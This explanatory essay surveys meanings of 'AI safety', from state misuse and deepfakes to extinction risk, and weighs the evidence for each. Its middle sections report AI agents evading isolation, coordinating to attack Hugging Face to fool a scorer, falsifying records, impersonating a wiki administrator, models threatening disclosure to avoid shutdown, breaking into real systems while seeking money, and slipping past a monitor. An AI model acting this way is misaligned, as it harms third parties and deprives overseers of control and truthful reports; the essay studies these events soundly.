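# The Range of Concerns Called AI Safety, from State Misuse and Deepfakes to Punishment by a Future AI

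## What "AI safety" refers to and what counts as evidence of a risk

AI safety is a field of research and, since about 2023, an area of government policy. Both aim to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, but people who use the term have very different harms in mind.

Some people worry about state misuse, meaning a government's use of AI to repress, surveil, deceive or unlawfully harm people, at home or abroad. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that hackers with links to states are using general-purpose AI (systems that can write, code and answer questions on many subjects) in their operations. Others worry about deepfakes, which are images, videos or audio recordings made or altered with AI to pass for real. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake spread the false news on social media that the candidate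 Catherine Connolly had withdrawn (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026). Another concern comes from a thought experiment that a user of the online forum LessWrong posted in 2010, which readers came to call Roko's basilisk. It describes a future AI that punishes simulated copies of people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it.

State misuse of AI, deepfakes, and punishment by a future AI have all been called AI safety concerns, though someone who works on one may never have thought about the others.

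### How the term spread

The worry predates the term "AI safety". In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every kind of intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, traces the idea from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an institute in 2000 to build what he called Friendly AI, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide public. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It converts the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory, and resists anyone who interferes because that would mean fewer paperclips. The astronomer Martin Rees was skeptical, comparing the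 belief in a coming "singularity", a point at which machine progress outruns human understanding, to the belief in the Rapture.

People in this circle spoke of "Friendly AI" or "machine ethics". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says he coined "AI safety" in 2010 as shorthand for "artificial intelligence safety engineering". In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016; the second name is evidently a joke) acknowledge that someone may have used the phrase informally before then, and they cite a 1995 article with "Safe AI" in its title. They estimate that about 100 people were working on the problem full time.

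*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published the same year, did the most to widen the term. Amodei, Olah and colleagues noted that public discussions often used "AI safety" for the risk of accidents in machine learning. They set out to study accidents without invoking superintelligence, which they thought made debate needlessly speculative. They illustrated five problems with an office cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that way is faster (side effects), or switch off its own vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess (reward hacking). It might throw out somebody's phone because asking the owner every time is impractical (scalable oversight), learn about electrical outlets by putting a wet mop in one (safe exploration), or carry habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous (robustness when conditions change).

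After that, the term "AI safety" came to cover everything from a broken vase to the end of humanity, which some people disliked. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) rejects the term as misleading because it could also include the safety of self-driving cars. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, instead came to use the word "safety" more. According to *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), the word was rare in the company's writing from 2016 to 2018, but by mid-2025 it had become a central term that connected related concerns in a single "AI safety" story.

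Policymakers took up the term in 2023. That May, hundreds of experts signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, that autumn's AI Safety Summit in Britain concentrated on bad actors who use AI for things like biological or cyber attacks, and on advanced systems that slip out of human control. Governments at the summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report. The 2025 edition included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but Bengio and colleagues left these out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

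### Causes of harm and sizes of harm

Several terms in this debate describe the cause of a harm. Misuse means that a person harms others with an AI system on purpose, and the system may work perfectly. Amodei and colleagues use "accident" for cases where designers have one task in mind and the system they build for it produces harmful results they did not expect. An accident does not require a malfunction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes clear that a system can carry out its task very effectively and still do what its designers wanted to avoid.

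*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes keeping "AI safety" for unintended harm and "AI security" for resistance to deliberate attacks on a system. The distinction matters in practice because the defenses differ. In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a CRC checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message. Bob recomputes it from what he receives, and if the numbers differ, he knows that noise has damaged the message. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who wants to deceive Bob, because she can change the message and attach a new checksum to match. To guard against her, Alice needs a message authentication code (MAC), which depends on a secret key. State misuse does not fit neatly into either category. If a police force buys a working face-recognition system and uses it to hunt down protesters, the police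 intend the harm, but nobody has attacked the system.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Hadshar describes two ways it can come about. In specification gaming, the system does what its designers literally asked for but not what they meant. For example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the program drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because circling scored more points. Similarly, a 2019 healthcare screening system predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how sick they were. Hospitals spend less on Black patients because they have unequal access to care, so the system rated them healthier than white patients even when they had more chronic illness. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that coincides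 with the intended one during training but diverges from it later.

Whether a system is misaligned depends on whose values it is judged against. Burden calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, institution or humanity as a whole, so a system could be well aligned with a government and dangerous to the people that government rules. "Loss of control" is the usual term for AI systems acting against their operators' intentions when nobody can readily correct them.

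A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as a million deaths. Writers set the threshold in different places, and some set none. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), for example, describes a catastrophic risk simply as a risk of "large-scale harm". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Humanity could recover from a disaster that killed a million people but, by definition, not from an existential one. An existential disaster need not involve mass death, since the permanent loss of human control over the future might qualify. Qiao and colleagues put catastrophic and existential risks in one category, so readers have to check which of the two a given claim is about.

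### How far off, and how well supported

Researchers have often sorted these worries into "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that these labels conflate four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. This causes misunderstandings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI with survey data on how few experts expected such systems soon. But as Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied, Bostrom's argument did not assume they were coming soon.

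Researchers also tend to collaborate with others who share their concerns. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analyzed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and divided the field into a "safety" camp, concerned largely with advanced systems and existential risk, and an "ethics" camp, concerned with bias and other present harms. About 83 percent of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp.

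How far off a harm is and how good the evidence for it is are separate questions in judging a risk. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in something like a billion years, and the evidence for this is excellent. A harm that may already be happening can be very hard to establish. For example, between June 2022 and June 2026 the number of South Koreans aged 15 to 29 in work fell by 285,000, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries with high exposure to AI. But the Bank of Korea, whose figures Qiao and colleagues report, could not separate the effect of AI from other influences such as changes in hiring.

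### Five grades of evidence

The evidence on AI risks comes in roughly five grades: recorded incidents, measured effects, experiments on present systems, expert forecasts, and argument alone.

A recorded incident shows that something can happen. In July 2025, for example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) on a coding platform deleted a company's live database, although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. It is much harder to tell how common such events are. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers media reports of AI incidents and hazards. It logged about 2,700 for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than that in the first eight months of 2026. Qiao and colleagues warn against reading this as growth in the harm itself, since the totals also depend on what journalists cover and how the monitor collects its reports.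 A secret surveillance program, for instance, may never make the news. Counts also depend on what qualifies as a failure. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list of AI failures includes both a nuclear early-warning system's false alarm in 1983 and a Go program's loss of a game. Knowing that an incident happened also doesn't tell us what effect it had. The record of the Connolly video shows that it circulated and that the platform removed it, but not whether it changed any votes.

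Identifying the consequences of using AI requires a comparison. In a mathematics experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, some had an AI tutor that could simply give them the answers. These students did better in practice sessions, but when researchers took the tutor away for the exam, they scored about 17 percent lower than students who had never had AI help. The difference can be attributed to the tutor because the other students show what would have happened without it. The Korean job figures lack such a comparison, so they show a change but do not establish its cause. The tutoring result covers only one subject and one way of using AI, so it would be rash to conclude from it that AI makes people worse at thinking in general.

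Researchers stage some harms because they are too dangerous to wait for or depend on situations that rarely arise. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional companies where they faced replacement or shutdown. Some of the models threatened to disclose sensitive information to prevent it. The experiment shows that present systems can behave this way under those conditions, which is worth knowing before anyone gives them access to real email, but it doesn't show how often they would do so in ordinary offices. Bengio and colleagues also stress that models have become better at telling tests from real use. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would elsewhere, or it might play along with an obviously contrived plot, so the test could understate or overstate the risk. Results can also fail to carry over for more ordinary reasons. In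 experiments, AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, yet Bengio and colleagues found that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not widespread.

People often rely on expert forecasts to judge the risk of events that have never happened. Burden cites an evaluation that put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5 percent, and a survey in which prominent researchers disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely and were mostly very unsure of their own estimates. Forecasts are good evidence of what informed people believe, and they can expose disagreements that vaguer language would hide. But we usually judge forecasters by their track record, and nobody has one for human extinction. The results also depend on who is asked. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, and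 acknowledged that none of them was a skeptic. One of the six gave conceptual arguments about 60 percent of the weight and empirical examples 40, but admitted to "pulling this out of the air a little bit".

The remaining kind of evidence is argument alone, which can show, sometimes precisely, that a conclusion follows if certain premises hold. Suppose designers give an AI system a shutdown button and assign a value to being shut down. If that value is lower than the value of carrying on, the system does best by stopping anyone from pressing the button. If it is higher, the system does best by making people press it. Burden reports that a system made indifferent between the two has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. This all assumes the system maximizes expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.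 People plainly do not behave this way, and it is unclear whether a very capable AI would.

Arguments about what most possible AI systems would do don't by themselves show what the systems people build will do. Bostrom and others hold that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to acquire resources and resist interference. The researcher Ben Garfinkel replied that most possible ways to build an airplane leave some window open, but this tells us nothing about real airplanes, because engineers choose designs with the windows closed. Whether AI developers will select against dangerous behavior as reliably is an empirical question that argument alone can't settle. Roko's basilisk is also supported only by argument.

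A concern can move from one grade of evidence to another. When Hadshar reviewed the case for misaligned, power-seeking AI in 2023, there were no public examples in real systems, and the case rested mostly on conceptual argument. Anthropic's staged tests came two years later. Qiao and colleagues report that in 2026 an OpenAI model got around its controls and affected real infrastructure, and that Anthropic's models reached outside systems from misconfigured test environments. These incidents show that AI systems can cross boundaries their operators meant to enforce. Whether a more capable system would seek lasting power over people still has to be judged from the other grades of evidence.

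## The view that AI safety means preventing catastrophe

Some of the people who have worried about AI longest want to reserve the term "AI safety" for preventing human extinction, the permanent loss of human control over the future, or disasters on a similar scale. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different projects. Yudkowsky said they should have different names because it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently.

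Yudkowsky would call a very powerful AI safe if using it carried at most a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He sets the bar this low because he expects that such a system, built with present methods, would almost certainly kill everyone. He thinks nearly all the difficulty is in making that outcome less than nearly certain. Someone who sees the problem this way is unlikely to find the term "AI safety" useful if it also covers unfair loans.

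People who hold this view single out these outcomes mainly because nobody can undo them. Engineers can learn why a bridge fell and build the next one better, and a court can release somebody whom the police arrested because of a faulty face match. After an extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake or correct it. Another reason is that extinction would kill more than eight billion people, more than any disaster in history, and prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after them. Philosophers disagree about how much those missing lives should count.

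People who hold this view also say that too few people work on the problem. That was true in 2016, when Yampolskiy and Spellchecker put the number working on it full time at about 100, but it is a weaker reason now. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. This work may still fall far short of what the problem needs. But neglect is a reason to fund work on a problem, and it seems a poor basis for defining AI safety, since extinction would still be a safety problem even if enough people worked on it.

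People still worry about catastrophe. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026), the forum name of Yudkowsky's longtime colleague Nate Soares, wrote in November that the people who run AI companies often admit there is a substantial risk of superintelligent machines wiping everyone out. He argues that their excuse for building the machines anyway is that they can't stop the race and can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares doesn't claim to know whether that is moral, but he thinks anyone who takes on the responsibility must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

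Some people who share this concern don't think the word "safety" is worth arguing over. Some researchers started saying "AI existential safety" instead. Others prefer "alignment", partly because "safety" suggests that a harmless but useless machine would count as a success. They want powerful AI to exist eventually and to turn out well.

### How people could lose control

Most of the concern rests on an argument about loss of control, which starts from companies wanting AI systems that pursue goals. Here, a system pursues a goal if it picks actions for their effect on some outcome and tries something else when an action fails, whether or not it has feelings or desires. Such systems are useful because a customer can hand over a whole project instead of giving instructions one step at a time. METR (2026) notes in its June progress report that agents can recreate complex programs without seeing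 the source code, including some that would take a person weeks.

This is hard to dispute, but the argument also requires systems whose aims extend beyond an assigned task. An agent that spends days rebuilding a program is pursuing a goal that somebody gave it and that ends with the job. Companies might never build systems with further-reaching aims, or they might build them without meaning to.

Developers could build them by accident because of how training works. They reward a modern AI model's behavior rather than writing goals into it, and training strengthens whatever inside the model produced that behavior. A model that aims at good work and a model that aims at a good score will act alike as long as good work is the only way to score well. When there is another way, a model can take it, as the racing boat described earlier did by circling for points. Critics can fairly answer that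 a rough match between a model's goals and its developers' goals is often good enough, since most employees don't share their employer's goals exactly and offices still function. How far a system's goals can differ from its developers' before it becomes dangerous depends on how much it can do and whether anyone can correct it.

Advocates of the argument expect correction to be difficult, because many different goals would give a system reason to gather resources and resist interference. In a toy example, a system can bring about any one of ten outcomes, nine of which require it to keep running and one of which requires it to be switched off. If we know nothing about its goal and treat each outcome as equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, the chance that it does best by staying on is nine in ten. With a thousand outcomes, of which only one requires it to be off, the chance is 999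 in a thousand. Many goals would also give the system reason to acquire money and computing power, which put more outcomes within reach, and to protect its goal from being changed, because a system with a new goal would stop working toward the old one.

The calculation depends entirely on the assumption that each outcome is equally likely to be the system's favorite. Developers don't choose goals at random, which was Ben Garfinkel's point when he replied that real airplanes don't fly with their windows open. A system trained to accept shutdown should resist it less often than a system with a random goal would. But developers can only penalize resistance they notice, so they might end up with a system that resists only when it is likely to get away with it.

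That leaves oversight, which, on this argument, will weaken as AI becomes more capable. A programmer can read a hundred lines of code but not a million lines that an AI wrote overnight. A more capable system is also better at recognizing tests and finding gaps in its monitoring. But overseers get better tools too, including AI models that read other models' work, so it isn't obvious whether the overseers or the systems they monitor gain more. In June, METR thought the models of the time would find it very hard to fool monitors.

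Even if all of this is right, it shows only that people could lose control of AI systems. To cause extinction, a system would also need the means to defeat everyone who tried to stop it and a goal incompatible with human survival. In the summer of 2026, AI systems provided researchers with something more concrete to study than arguments.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and set up a message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

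OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which also studies AI risk. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts.

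The trouble started because some agents had impossible tasks. The flaws they were given could not be exploited, which the designers of ExploitGym hadn't realized. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags and disqualify cheats. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have just handed in their flags. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked.

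This is good evidence that training can give a system a goal its developers didn't intend. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, and the agents worked for a passing score. It's also evidence about how far agents will go, because their notes show that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. At least one agent judged it malicious and stayed out.

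Many of these agents sacrificed their own tasks to help others, whereas the textbook argument for self-preservation predicts that a system will resist being switched off because it can't finish its task once it is off. One coordinator agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but teach the others something. A number of agents crashed or ended their own runs this way. Wijk and colleagues attribute the cooperation partly to a general inclination to help "peers". This cooperation should worry an overseer at least as much as self-preservation would, because stopping one agent does not stop a plan that hundreds of others share.

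Some agents also falsified the record of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found such entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. All the cases they noticed were small tests, and in all the relevant reasoning they saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. The researchers couldn't rule out having missed larger falsifications, since better ones would be harder to spot.

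The investigation had other limits. The researchers had more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI models that they describe as often unreliable. They couldn't run the internal OpenAI model that was most involved. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, and the researchers say that wanting to keep companies willing to invite investigators affected some of their drafting choices. Their agreement also didn't cover how training had produced the behavior or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are the questions that matter most to anyone worried about extinction.

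Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, and the attack on it ended. People could still stop these agents once they noticed them, but stopping them everywhere took longer. OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its own infrastructure after that date.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and nobody had told them which systems they were allowed to attack. Anthropic published its assessment in September, after searching about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and finding none as serious.

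The worst case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Along the way it needed an email address, which required a phone number, which required money, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. This was a small-scale example of the pursuit of resources predicted in the argument for loss of control. The model didn't have to be given a desire for money to seek it, because it needed money to continue the exercise.

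Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic took these statements largely at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that the company had told Congress much the same in a letter it later walked back. Anthropic changed its assessment after rerunning the model from points midway through the incident with edited evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but continued much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system.

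Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue, and that the model was reckless about harm. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real, but in most of the reruns it kept going.

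These results are mixed evidence on oversight. Anthropic's tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe, and its first search of the transcripts missed one of the four incidents. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's chain of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. We would expect this kind of failure if the argument for loss of control is right. But Anthropic found that its new monitors for blocking actions in real time reliably caught the behavior. Two newer models also did better in a simulated version of the exercise, taking severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, against about 80 percent for Mythos 5. They took those actions only after stating that they were in a simulation. They were right, so it's hard to know what they would do outside one.

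Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It also believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Someone who thinks of AI safety as ordinary engineering could therefore see them as the same kind of problem as the cleaning robot and its wet mop. People worried about catastrophe would reply that the absence of a larger goal is little comfort, because a model did real damage while trying to complete an assigned exercise.

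Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to calling the agents in such events "rogue" because it describes software as if it were a person, which makes for good headlines but obscures what went wrong. Moody is right that the word suggests a rebellion, and neither investigation found one. He still takes the events seriously, and describes a separate case in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to collaborate on their tasks and imitated its administrator's username by replacing a Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

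### How much danger present models pose

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2026) reached a similar judgment about a newer model in March 2026, though it found parts of Anthropic's case weak. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

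Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk is "low" because its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior. Anthropic is less confident about what would happen if it had missed such misalignment, and says only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models' abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models get bigger.

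METR reviewed this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behavior. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

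The reason METR gave matters more than the rating. A model that is safe because it has good goals or because people can reliably stop it might stay safe as it improves, but one that is safe because it isn't capable enough becomes less safe with each improvement, and AI companies keep improving their models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) suggests that this protection could disappear quickly. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

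The evidence of 2026 supports much of the argument for loss of control, at least on a small scale. Agents pursued goals their developers hadn't intended, sought resources and access to achieve them, and sometimes got past the people and programs monitoring them. The evidence gives much less support to the claim that losing control would lead to extinction. A catastrophe can leave most people alive, so even a high rating for catastrophic risk would not by itself mean that extinction was likely. Nobody has seen a system keep up a hidden aim from one task to the next for months, or survive a determined effort by its developers to shut it down. This lack of observations doesn't tell us much either way, because a system able to do these things might give us few chances to observe it beforehand, and we would also have seen nothing if no such system were ever going to exist.

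### The case against a wider meaning

Advocates of the narrow meaning also worry that a wide one will hurt their cause. Early in 2024 Google's Gemini model produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and critics of "woke AI" eagerly attacked it. That March, members of a committee that advised the White House on AI held a panel on what "AI safety" should include. One attendee told Albergotti they feared that the term now linked content moderation, an inherently political matter, to problems the parties didn't dispute, like bioweapons. If conservatives came to think "AI safety" meant diversity policies, they might reject all of it.

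Anthony Aguirre, who ran the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with existential risks, wanted people to be specific: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who worked on AI bias, most of whom he thought scornful of extinction risk, were deliberately widening the term to kill efforts to prevent extinction. He offered no evidence of a plan. A more ordinary explanation is that "AI safety" had begun to attract money and official attention, and people with other worries about AI had good reason to want a share.

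Albergotti also made an argument about institutions. The American agency for workplace safety protects workers from physical injury, and it would probably do that worse if it also had to handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. By the same logic, the people guarding against AI-assisted bioweapons shouldn't also have to decide how diverse an image generator's pictures are. This is a sensible argument for separate teams, but both teams could still belong to AI safety, just as surgeons and psychiatrists both belong to medicine despite doing very different work.

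Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputed the history, saying that AI safety had always covered a mixture of issues and that the British government had tried to narrow it to advanced systems. The record partly supports both sides. Most of the people who used the phrase early on were worried about superintelligence, but by 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was discussing accidents as small as a robot breaking a vase. Some people who worry about extinction, and who complain that the term has been diluted, think their own side began widening it at about that time, to make a concern that sounded eccentric seem respectable by putting it next to self-driving cars.

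The political prediction has held up fairly well. People in the field complain that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry have used the association with "wokeness" to dismiss every concern called AI safety, including extinction, and some organizations now say "AI security" instead. A narrower term might have been attacked too, since anyone who tells a very profitable industry to slow down will make enemies.

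### State control, deepfakes and the basilisk

People who reserve "AI safety" for catastrophes would still include one kind of state misuse. If a government, or a small group that had seized one, used AI to make its rule impossible to end, humanity could permanently lose most of its prospects without anybody dying. This view excludes ordinary repression, however cruel, because a later government can dismantle a surveillance program and release its victims. The argument that humans could lose control of AI doesn't help assess the risk of permanent rule, because it concerns systems that escape their operators' intentions. A dictator would want a system that obeyed perfectly, so success at alignment could make permanent rule easier.

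On this view, most deepfakes aren't a safety problem either. The false video of Catherine Connolly's withdrawal could have misled voters, but anyone could check whether she was still running. A fake that started a nuclear war would count, but only because of the war. Aguirre's advice applies here, since deepfakes can be a serious problem without being called a safety problem.

Defining AI safety as preventing catastrophe doesn't by itself exclude Roko's basilisk. If a future AI punished huge numbers of simulated people, and they could suffer, the harm might be as vast and irreversible as anything on the list. People who worry about extinction leave the basilisk out because they see no believable way for it to happen. The AI they fear would use the world's resources for its own goal and let people die as a side effect. It would have no reason to spend any of those resources on punishing people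 for what they had failed to do before it existed.

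## The view that AI safety covers every harm from AI

The widest use of "AI safety" covers any work meant to stop AI from harming people, whether the harm is extinction or an unfair loan. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend this use, which they call the Safety Conception. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

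Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect most researchers to agree with this view, but they think many apply something narrower in practice. Philosophers distinguish the concept people believe they are using (the manifest concept) from the one that guides their decisions (the operative concept). A club might sincerely say that anyone can join and then admit only its members' friends. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point to Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defines the field by accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences and then says it is particularly concerned with existential risks. Their other examples are mostly similar mission statements and definitions. These show what people emphasize, but a field can emphasize one kind of harm and still work on others. Records of whom the field hires, funds and publishes would be better evidence of whether it excludes anyone.

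Their main argument is that people ought to use a concept of AI safety that explains why the field's typical projects belong together and that helps to reduce harm. Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods seldom depend on how big the harm is. A language model can write both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained such things. A definition limited to future catastrophes would leave out much of what safety researchers do. Treating AI safety as a branch of engineering would leave out philosophical work on whether capable systems would seek power, which has been central to the field from the start.

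Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the wide concept would reduce harm. They imagine one research community that supports projects according to how much harm it expects them to prevent, and another that considers only catastrophic harms from future systems. The first can support anything the second can, so it should prevent at least as much harm if its judgment is good. They also expect the second community to reward the wrong things. If two teams ran the same experiments on today's models, only the team that presented its results as lessons for future systems would get credit for safety work.

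People who worry about extinction might fear that this view would make their research a lower priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that the research would no longer get priority automatically but would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it wouldn't.

The Safety Conception includes concerns other than extinction, but funders still have to compare a large number of unfair loans with a small chance of extinction, and the two sides disagree about that comparison. A person who shares Yudkowsky's expectations could accept the definition and still spend every dollar on preventing extinction. Based on the definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that research on social and catastrophic harms appear at the same conferences and that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

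The Safety Conception excludes some questions and projects. Whether a government has any right to let a machine decide who gets welfare payments is a question about legitimacy, and it arises even if the machine decides well. Winning compensation for people an AI system has already hurt is a matter of justice, and using AI to make good lives better isn't aimed at preventing harm. But work against state surveillance and deepfakes clearly counts as AI safety. So would an attempt to stop a future AI from punishing simulated people, because the definition depends on a project's aim, not on how likely the harm is. Likelihood matters only in deciding whether the project deserves support.

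### What safety researchers publish

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reached a similar conclusion by reading safety researchers' work. In November 2023 they searched two large academic databases for papers about AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential ones, for a total of 2,783 candidates, and kept 383 after reading them.

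Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, which includes image classifiers that perform badly because somebody mislabeled their training pictures. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes mathematical work on machines that tamper with their own rewards, along with a few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that equating AI safety with preventing extinction drives away engineers who don't share that concern and gives people who doubt the danger a reason to resist all safety measures.

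The ranking of risks partly reflects the search. Machine learning researchers call a model "robust" if it copes with bad data, so a search for that word will find many papers about bad data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out forums such as LessWrong and probably missed important preprints and company research. Much of the work on extinction appears in these places. Their review still refutes the idea that AI safety research is only about extinction, but it can't show how the whole field divides its effort, especially now, because the search came before most of the work on today's agents.

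### Putting present harms first

Some critics of the narrow view think present harms deserve priority, not just equal consideration. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue this on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, an organization that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to longtermism, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, and to the calculations its supporters use.

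Suppose a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save a million lives in expected value, more than a health program that is certain to save 900,000. With enough future people, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost anything we could do for people alive today. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities in these sums come from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened, so we can't check them as we can check a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times. They also reject the idea that a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh a violation of somebody's basic rights.

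These are good objections to arguments that rely on huge future populations, but the case for worrying about extinction doesn't have to rely on them. A 1 percent chance of killing the eight billion people alive now is an expected loss of 80 million lives. The objection about probabilities still applies, because the 1 percent estimate needs to be justified.

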